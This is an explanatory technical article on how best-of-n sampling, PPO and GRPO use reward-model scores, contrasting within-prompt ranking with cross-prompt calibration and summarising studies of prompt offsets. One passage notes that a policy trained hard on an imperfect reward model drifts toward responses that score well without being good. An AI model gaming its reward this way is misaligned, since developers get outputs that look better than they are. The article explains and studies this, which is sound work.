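# Within-prompt ranking and cross-prompt reward calibration in best-of-n, GRPO and PPO

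## How best-of-n, PPO and GRPO use a reward model

Best-of-n sampling, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) all use a reward model to get better responses from a language model. The reward model is a second model that scores the language model's responses. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, which change the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The three methods use the scores in different calculations, so an error in the scores that harms one method may not harm another.

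A user sends a prompt $x$, and a language model returns a response $y$. The model builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. The probability that the policy $\pi$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$.

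### The reward model

Many requests, such as those for a clear explanation or a good poem, have answers that no program can check. People can usually compare two answers, though, so developers have an annotator, or sometimes another language model, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained on these comparisons assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to any prompt $x$ and response $y$. This number is only an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality the developers care about.

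The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A difference of 1 means that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 about 95%. This difference is the reward gap. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers typically take an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs one number at the end of the response, and adjust the whole to minimise

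$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Both responses in every term answer the same prompt. Nothing in the formula compares a response to one prompt with a response to another, which is where the worry about comparing scores across prompts begins.

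### The objective that PPO and GRPO share

Both training methods look for a policy with a high average score that stays near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

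The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect. A policy trained hard enough to raise its score will drift towards responses that score well without being good, and the penalty keeps it near text on which the scores are more likely to be reliable. Lambert notes, however, that many projects that train models to reason switch the penalty off entirely, and Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found that TRL, an open-source training library, sets $\beta$ to zero by default.

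PPO and GRPO both climb this objective with small steps. The policy produces a response, the method attaches a number $A$ to it, the advantage, and the step moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A positive advantage $A$ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of $A$. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they compute $A$.

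### One prompt, three methods

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old. The policy writes four responses, and the reward model scores them 3.8, 1.4, 0.6 and −1.8.

**Best-of-n**, with $n = 4$, returns the $y_i$ with the largest $r(x, y_i)$, which here is the response that scored 3.8. It doesn't change the policy's parameters. The user gets a better answer, but every prompt requires generating four new responses.

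**PPO** can work with a single response to each prompt. Say that it draws the one that scored 1.4. Whether 1.4 is good news depends on what was to be expected, and in the usual version of PPO a separate network, the value function or critic, supplies the expectation. Given the prompt and however much of the response exists so far, the value function $V$ predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of token $t$, in its simplest form, is

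$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that token and $G_t$ is the return, the total reward from token $t$ to the end. The reward model contributes only at the last token. PPO also subtracts a small KL penalty from the reward at every token, so $G_t$ is the final score less the penalties still to come. (Most implementations replace this difference with generalized advantage estimation, which combines the prediction errors of several later steps.)

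Leaving the KL penalty aside, suppose the value function predicts 2.0 for the tides prompt before the response begins. The first token then has an advantage of 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6, and PPO makes it less likely. If the prediction were 0.5, the advantage would be +0.9 and PPO would make the token more likely. The prediction can also change during the response. If it falls from 2.0 to 1.5 by the halfway point, the tokens there have an advantage of only −0.1. PPO trains the value function alongside the policy, bringing its predictions closer to the returns from the latest responses.

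PPO often takes several steps on the same batch of responses, and it guards against moving too far by clipping. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, the expression becomes constant, so that token stops contributing to the update.

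**GRPO** keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The four scores for the tides prompt have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Standard GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the advantages don't include it.

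The table compares the methods. The PPO column gives the advantage of the first token if the value function predicts 2.0, again without the KL penalty.

| Score | Best-of-4 | PPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | keep | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| 1.4 | discard | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | discard | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| −1.8 | discard | −3.8 | −1.4 |

GRPO makes the response that scored 1.4 slightly more likely because its score is above the group's average. PPO makes the same response less likely because its score is below the prediction of a value network trained on many other prompts.

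### Where GRPO came from, and who uses what

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), a report on a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced GRPO. The paper objects to the value function partly because it is typically a network about as large as the policy, so training both takes a lot of memory and computation. The value function is also hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one. The paper adds that GRPO's advantage suits reward models because it compares outputs for the same question, and reward models typically learn from such comparisons. The paper's GRPO run used groups of 64 responses, a $\beta$ of 0.04 and about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions.

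PPO came first in this field. According to Lambert, it was widely understood that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO for ChatGPT, and many early efforts elsewhere built on that. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO with a learned critic has dominated, but that recent work favours methods without a critic, such as GRPO. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, call both "widely used". GRPO is especially common for training on reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer and replace a learned reward model.

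Variants of GRPO are also common in open-source training frameworks. By October 2026, all seven frameworks that Pan examined included GSPO, which applies the clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens, and six included Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. These counts cover what the frameworks include, which can differ from what people run. Best-of-n is harder to track because it doesn't change the model, but Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

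### The argument from best-of-n to GRPO

With the three procedures in view, it is tempting to reason as follows.

1. Best-of-n needs only the correct order of the responses within each prompt.
2. GRPO also needs only the correct order within each prompt.
3. PPO needs the correct order within each prompt and, in addition, scores that are comparable across prompts.
4. Therefore a reward model's best-of-n results should predict its GRPO results better than its PPO results.

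Here, "predict" means getting the comparison between reward models right. One could measure the quality of the responses that each of a dozen reward models picks in best-of-n, then use each reward model to train one policy with GRPO and another with PPO. The best-of-n ranking of the reward models should resemble the GRPO ranking more closely than the PPO ranking.

A hypothetical reward model ranks the responses to every prompt perfectly but adds ten points to every response to a cooking question. An addition like this, the same for all responses to one prompt, is a prompt offset. It does not affect best-of-n, because every candidate gets the same ten points and the same one wins. In GRPO, the offset also raises the group's mean by ten, so it cancels out of every advantage. PPO compares the score with the value function's prediction, and if that prediction does not account for the offset,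 even a poor answer about cooking gets a large positive advantage. This reward model would get a perfect score on a best-of-n test, and by this reasoning that score would be a fair guide to how well the model works in GRPO but a misleading one for PPO.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state the premise about GRPO in *GRRM*, a paper on machine translation. Starting from the advantage formula, they observe that GRPO responds to relative quality within the group and not to absolute scores, and conclude that it depends on the reward model's ability to rank the group accurately. They argue that any pair in the wrong order pushes the policy the wrong way. They therefore built a reward model that reads all the candidate translations of a sentence together and ranks them before it assigns scores. By design, those scores have no meaning outside their own group. They used the same model as the reward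 for GRPO and to pick the best translation from a finished policy, which is roughly the pairing of uses that the argument relies on.

The premise about PPO is based on its use of a single value network for all prompts. The network's predictions for one prompt depend on what it has learned from the others, so on this reasoning, scores whose scale varies between prompts would make those predictions less accurate.

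Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that a good test should predict how a reward model will perform in use, without the need to run the full experiment. That experiment takes much more work with PPO than with best-of-n. For best-of-n, they generated 16 responses to each test prompt once, with one fixed policy, and each reward model only had to score those responses, so they could test 113 reward models, compared with 17 for PPO.

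A training run cannot reuse responses in that way, because the policy changes as it learns and has to keep generating new responses for the reward model to score. Developers also often repeat the run with other settings before they trust the result. At 64 responses per question, one pass through the questions in *DeepSeekMath* would take more than nine million responses. If the argument is sound, a team that plans to use GRPO can shortlist reward models with a best-of-n test, which takes little compute, and put some trust in the shortlist. A team that plans to use PPO would also need to check scores across prompts before committing to the run.

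## What reward scores mean within a prompt and across prompts

Whether an argument about best-of-n also applies to GRPO depends on which features of the scores each method uses. Suppose that, besides the tides prompt, another prompt asks how long to boil an egg. The policy again writes four responses, and the reward model scores them.

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D | Mean | Standard deviation |
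|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Egg | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The worst egg answer scores higher than three of the four tides answers. The policy may be better at questions about eggs, or the reward model may give a high score to almost any text about eggs, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Four properties of a set of scores

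The scores for a prompt rank the responses to it. Applying an increasing function to those scores doesn't change the ranking, and the function can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, if the tides scores were replaced with 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the egg scores were squared, response A would still rank first and response D last under both prompts.

Applying an increasing function to a prompt's scores can change the gaps between them. For example, replacing the tides scores with 4, 3, 2 and 1 reduces the gap between A and B from 2.4 to 1. A shift, which changes the prompt offset, adds the same amount to all of a prompt's scores and so preserves the gaps, even if that amount differs between prompts. Subtracting 3 from the egg scores gives 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and the gap between A and B is still 0.6.

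The offset shifts the mean of the prompt's scores, but the mean also depends on how good the responses are, so the mean alone isn't enough to determine the offset. Rescaling the scores around their mean by a positive factor doesn't change the offset. For example, quadrupling each egg score's distance from the mean of 4.0 gives 6.8, 4.4, 3.6 and 1.2. The mean and the order stay the same, but every gap is four times as large.

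The reward spread is the standard deviation of the scores of a policy's responses to one prompt. It is 2.0 for tides and 0.5 for eggs. Shifting a prompt's scores doesn't change its spread, but rescaling them does, and quadrupling the eggs scores makes the two spreads equal. Rescaling preserves the ratio between spreads only if it uses the same factor for every prompt. Doubling all eight scores gives spreads of 4.0 and 1.0, which still differ by a factor of four.

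Rescaling all of a reward model's scores in this way doesn't matter within that model, but it makes raw gaps hard to compare between models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, measured an average bias of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, and attributed much of this difference to arbitrary scales.

Cross-prompt calibration requires the right offset for each prompt, so that equal scores mean the same thing across prompts, and a consistent scale, so that equal gaps between scores do too.

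### Why Bradley-Terry training leaves the offset open

Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and let $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + c(x) - r(x, y_2) - c(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these score differences, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on any set of same-prompt comparisons.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent. They conclude that one should avoid directly comparing scores for different prompts, because some choice of $c$ reverses any such comparison. In the table, the best egg answer scores 4.7 and the best tides answer scores 3.8. Subtracting 3 from every egg score lowers the 4.7 to 1.7 and reverses the order, yet both versions fit the preference data equally well. (Wu, Zhu and colleagues also prove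 that PPO, unlike the method they propose, can update the policy differently under equivalent rewards.) Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the same short proof and describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt.

The problem is milder in the Bradley-Terry model's traditional use, ranking players or teams. Adding a constant to every score still leaves every predicted result unchanged, as the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes. But if matches link all the teams in a league, directly or through common opponents, a single constant covers the whole league and doesn't affect the rankings. The same holds for public leaderboards of chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one that ranked 130 language models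 from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Preference data for a reward model are more like thousands of tiny leagues that never play each other, so each prompt has its own free constant.

Offsets that the loss doesn't determine aren't necessarily random, though, because one network scores every prompt. They depend on the network's starting weights and on how it generalises from one text to another. They could reflect something real, such as how well the policy usually handles that kind of question, but the loss won't correct them if they don't.

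One way to constrain the offsets is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues study annotations of this kind and argue that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage. The difference in scores for a cross-prompt pair contains $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, so the loss now depends on the offsets.

Whether an open offset is harmful depends on how the scores are used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Data are sufficient for a use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. Best-of-n passes this test, as the cooking example showed. Choosing the best four of all eight responses in the table fails it, because the original scores select three egg answers and one tides answer, while the shifted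 scores select two of each.

### What the size of a gap measures

Gaps are different, because Bradley-Terry training does determine them. If $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the formula can be turned around to give

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Each preference probability corresponds to exactly one gap in reward. In the table, A scores 2.4 higher than B on the tides prompt and 0.6 higher on the egg prompt. These gaps correspond to probabilities of about 92% and 65% that A is preferred.

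The unit is therefore agreement between judges, which is not the same as quality. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model, and so its unit, from assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator misjudges it by a personal error, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between an annotator's two errors follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly.

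The standard distribution fixes the size of the errors, and the derivation assumes that this size is the same for every prompt. If the errors on prompt $x$ instead have scale $s(x)$, a true difference in quality $\Delta$ produces a preference probability of $\sigma(\Delta / s(x))$, and the reward model learns a gap of $\Delta / s(x)$. Each prompt's reward gaps are therefore rescaled by a separate positive factor. On a prompt where annotators make errors half as large, the same difference in quality gives a gap twice as large. The tides answers in the table have four times the spread of the egg answers, which could be because they differ more in quality or because annotators agree more readily about them.

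Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same large reward gap, although the spelling error is trivial and the medical advice could injure someone.

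This matters most when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum give a hypothetical example with two models and three prompts. The first model removes a medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while the second is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall. They prove that no algorithm that learns only from such comparisons can always find the model that the developer would prefer.

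Annotators gave a direct measure of importance by stating how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for over 25,000 pairs. One pair with a high value, 6.34, contained a full answer about data structures and a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error code. One with a low value, 0.13, contained two accurate answers that differed mainly in formality and detail. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on choices. Some of this advantage is expected, since only the first model had trained on amounts of money, but the difference should have been smaller if choices carried the same information about importance.

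Even the preference probabilities are hard to learn in practice. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a typical dataset contains only one comparison for any given pair, and a single choice cannot show whether judges would split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. The reward model has to infer the split from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing information with indirect signs of a strong preference, such as a fast decision or agreement between annotators. It compares these signs only within groups where the comparison is fair, such as one annotator's decisions, because some people decide faster than others. On synthetic data with known true values, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% as much data.

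Kaufmann and colleagues also introduce a measure of gaps that ignores order. It is the correlation, across pairs of items, between the sizes of the true and predicted differences. A reward model can do well on order and badly on this measure, or the reverse. Order is enough for some uses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to identify good responses needs to match the true reward only up to an increasing function, and they propose training ordinary classifiers for this purpose. The gaps between scores from a reward model trained to that standard may not be meaningful.

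### Training on ratings

A developer can also train a reward model to predict ratings, such as a helpfulness mark from 0 to 4. With scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$ for $n$ responses to one prompt, and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

A bar marks the mean over the prompt's responses. The term with $\bar{e}$ depends only on gaps, so a shift does not change it. The last term, the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating, ties the offset to the ratings. If the egg scores matched their ratings exactly, adding 3 to every score would raise the squared error from 0 to 9 but leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

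*WildReward* (2026) uses a related approach, fitting ordered levels of user satisfaction on one scale for all prompts. According to the paper, existing benchmarks mostly check rankings within a prompt. Its evaluation instead measures how often a satisfactory response outscores an unsatisfactory one when the two can come from different prompts. The paper reports that its model does better on this measure than conventional reward models.

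An offset learned from ratings is only as accurate as the ratings. If raters mark answers to easy questions generously, a reward model that predicts their marks perfectly will give easy questions a high offset.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much these offsets matter in released reward models. They start with data selection, where a developer scores responses to many prompts and keeps the best-scoring fraction of the whole collection as training data. Because this compares responses to different prompts, the offsets affect which ones the developer keeps.

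One of their measurements is the share of score variance that lies between prompts. In the table above, the two prompt means, 1.0 and 4.0, have a variance of 2.25, and the variance within the prompts averages 2.125. By this simple calculation, about 51% of the variance lies between prompts. Subtracting 3 from every egg score would reduce that share to zero without changing the gaps between scores within each prompt.

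On HelpSteer2, a public set of prompts and responses with human helpfulness ratings, six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters had shares between 0.34 and 0.64. The human ratings of the same responses had a share of about zero (−0.01). The raters' average mark was about the same for every prompt, while the reward models' average scores varied between prompts. The three models trained on pairwise preferences had shares of 0.45 to 0.64, and the three trained on ratings had only slightly lower shares, 0.34 to 0.57. Training on ratings therefore does not reliably remove excess variation between prompts, even though the loss penalises it.

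The mismatch is smaller on HelpSteer, an older dataset with different responses and raters. The human share there was 0.26, compared with 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 reward models and language-model judges.

A large share could come from meaningless offsets or from real differences in quality between prompts, and there is evidence of both. On HelpSteer, a reward model's mean score for a prompt correlated with the mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of this correlation comes from using the same responses for both means. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the two means from different halves of each prompt's responses, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. But human mean ratings from the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models captured a good part of the differences between prompts that the human ratings measured reliably.

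They then replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. Responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores, presumably because they resemble each other in subject and style. The correlation between the mean scores and the mean human ratings almost disappeared, falling to between −0.03 and 0.15. So some of the clustering by prompt occurs even when the reward model isn't given the original prompt, but the correlation with human ratings mostly depends on that prompt.

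Reward scores can include an offset for prompt length that human ratings don't support. In one comparison, all 17 released models gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human helpfulness ratings barely differed. For 10 of the 17 models, the drop was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings.

### Selecting responses across prompts

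To test whether training can make the offset useful, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. All three learned the differences between ratings within a prompt. The first also learned to match each prompt's mean score to its correct mean rating, the second was given shuffled mean ratings that belonged to other prompts, and the third had no target for the mean. They repeated this with five random seeds and two model sizes, then used each reward model to keep the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. The table gives the average human rating of the kept responses (from 0 to 4) and each reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses to the same prompt.

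| Parameters | Target for the mean | Within-prompt accuracy | Rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

The reward model with no target for the mean had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, yet it selected worse responses than the one with correct means. The difference was 0.118 points at the larger size and 0.095 at the smaller, with the same sign for every seed. Random selection would have given 2.850, so at the larger size leaving out the target for the mean removed about a quarter of the improvement over random selection. The accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that higher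 accuracy does harm, but much better evidence that within-prompt accuracy can fail to reflect a real difference between reward models.

A second experiment, which trained reward models on pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, allows a direct comparison with best-of-n. At the larger size, when each model again kept 30% of a pool, the reward model with correct means selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the two models instead picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the advantage was 0.016 points (95% interval −0.021 to 0.055), so the best-of-four test showed little difference between them.

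Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also did the opposite, removing the offset from finished reward models. For each HelpSteer prompt, they generated 12 extra responses with two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from the scores of the original four responses. This doesn't change any ranking or gap within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The model that lost the most had been 0.45 points better than random selection, so it lost about three quarters of its advantage. Two Claude models acting as judges showed the same effect, with losses of 0.10 and 0.22 points.

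The losses came from selecting fewer responses from prompts with good candidates and more from prompts with poor ones. Subtracting the means replaced 23 to 50% of the selected responses, and the new ones had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, against 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. Even with the raw scores, most of the possible improvement lay in changing how many responses were taken from each prompt. Choosing those numbers perfectly, while keeping the reward model's ranking within each prompt, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 more.

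These results depend partly on what counts as quality. About a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer's human ratings lies between prompts, so selecting more responses from prompts with higher average ratings raises the overall average. Subtracting the means also lowered the share of selected responses that followed verifiable instructions for all six reward models, and it lowered the content coverage of selected news summaries for five of them. But a developer who wants good examples for difficult prompts may have reason to accept a lower average rating.

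Testing across prompts helped only slightly in choosing among existing reward models. Among nine models, choosing one by the quality of its pooled selection rather than its within-prompt accuracy improved held-out selections by 0.04 points. This gain disappeared without the prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

None of these experiments used the scores as a reward in PPO or GRPO, but the study did include a small test of whether better selection leads to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected preference data with the raw scores and with the mean-subtracted scores, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The two selections overlapped only modestly, but judges did not prefer either resulting policy over the other. Each policy also won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the original model, so the training may have been too weak to reveal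 a difference. The judges were also unreliable. When the order of the two responses changed, one judge gave a consistent verdict on only about a quarter of the prompts, and the other on about a tenth.

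## Best-of-n depends only on the ranking within a prompt

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected responses from a pool of many prompts, the offsets changed the outcome. Best-of-n only ever compares candidates for the same prompt, and a strictly increasing function $f_x$ keeps those candidates in order, so the highest-scoring one stays the highest:

$$\arg\max_i f_x\big(r(x, y_i)\big) = \arg\max_i r(x, y_i)$$

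The first premise of the argument therefore holds, however much $f_x$ changes the gaps.

The function has to be strictly increasing because otherwise it can create ties. Rounding the egg scores of 4.7, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.3 down to whole numbers gives 4, 4, 3 and 3. A and B now tie, and if best-of-4 breaks ties at random, it returns the second-best answer half the time.

### How the weight moves to the top ranks

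Suppose the reward model has scored $m$ responses to a prompt, with no ties, and best-of-n draws $n$ of them at random. Call the highest-scoring response rank 1. The response with rank $i$ wins when the draw includes it and the other $n-1$ responses all come from the $m-i$ ranked below it. There are $\binom{m-i}{n-1}$ such draws out of $\binom{m}{n}$, so

$$P(\text{rank } i \text{ wins}) = \binom{m-i}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{m}{n}$$

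With $n = 2$, the tides prompt has six possible pairs of responses. A wins three of them, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none. The probabilities for eight scored responses are as follows.

| Rank | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 0% |
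| 5 | 12.5% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At $n = 4$, best-of-n selects one of the top three responses in 93% of draws, and the order of the bottom three has no effect on which response it selects.

The expected quality of best-of-n is the sum of each probability times the true reward of the response at that rank. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this as an efficient way to estimate best-of-n results, since one scored pool can be used for many values of $n$. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same weights to estimate the expected best of $k$ rewards. The reward model's scores affect the sum only through the ranks, but the sizes of the true rewards affect it directly. Swapping the ranks of two responses of nearly equal quality therefore changes the expected quality little, however far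 apart the reward model scores them.

If best-of-n draws fresh responses from the policy instead of a fixed pool, the winner falls on average at the $n/(n+1)$ quantile of the policy's score distribution, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. That is the 80th percentile for $n = 4$ and about the 98th for $n = 64$. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is $1 - 0.99^n$, or about 4% for $n = 4$ and 47% for $n = 64$. A reward model that is wrong only about responses in its top 1% of scores could therefore do well in a best-of-4 test but badly in best-of-64.

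### Why pairwise accuracy can miss the difference

Benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Four responses make six pairs. A reward model that swaps the best two gets five of the six right, and so does one that swaps the worst two, but only the first makes best-of-4 select the second-best response.

If we treat the tides scores as true rewards, swapping A and B is as large an error as swapping C and D, because both gaps are 2.4. The table gives the average loss in true reward from each swap when best-of-n draws from these four responses.

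| n | Swapping the best two | Swapping the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 |

With two candidates, the choice is a pairwise comparison, so every pair matters equally often. With three or more, swapping the best two responses changes the choice more often than swapping the worst two. A reward model with lower pairwise accuracy can even be better at best-of-n. For example, a model that ranks the best of four responses first but reverses the other three gets only half the pairs right, yet it always picks the best response in best-of-4. A model that swaps only the best two has 83% pairwise accuracy but always picks the second-best response.

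*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) tests for this problem in simulations and in real reward models. In some simulations, the reward model's errors varied most on the worst responses. With enough candidates, the top score then tends to go to a bad response with a large error in its favour. Quality fell as $n$ grew in several of these cases, in one of them even though ranking accuracy was 0.828.

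The real data covered 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. All six involved the same set of programming problems. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best on these problems at $n = 2$ and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by $n = 32$. Three others made the results worse as soon as $n$ rose above 1.

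Gui and colleagues found that ordinary ranking accuracy still predicted well which combinations would benefit from a smaller $n$. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97, and their own measure of the top eighth scored 0.98. Two reward models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in best-of-n performance, but in these data accuracy and performance mostly went together.

### A perfect ranking cannot be improved on

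*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one in best-of-n. A perfectly accurate reward model ranks any set of candidates in the same order as the true reward, so the candidate it ranks highest has the highest true reward in the set. Selecting from the same set with any other reward model can at most match that reward. Since this holds for every set, it also holds on average over the sets the policy might produce.

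Perfect accuracy here means ordering every possible pair of responses to the prompt correctly, including giving equal scores to responses of equal quality. A score of 100% on a benchmark would not establish this, because a benchmark contains only some of the pairs. The comparison also assumes a fixed policy, prompt and $n$, with candidates drawn independently from the policy. The proposition doesn't imply that a reward model with 90% accuracy beats one with 80%, and the example with A in first place shows that it need not.

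The proposition does establish that once a reward model ranks the responses correctly, correct gaps and offsets add nothing to best-of-n. Razin and colleagues contrast this with policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, where training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives the likely responses nearly equal rewards.

### Agreement that comes from differences between prompts

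Developers often check a scorer with a single number computed across all prompts, such as the correlation between its scores and human ratings. Per-prompt offsets change this number but don't affect best-of-n. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how misleading this number can be for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score responses.

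The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and the dataset's reference score stood in for the true reward. For each prompt, Landesberg picked the response with the highest GPT-5 score. He then computed the recovery, which is the improvement over a random pick divided by the improvement a perfect pick would give.

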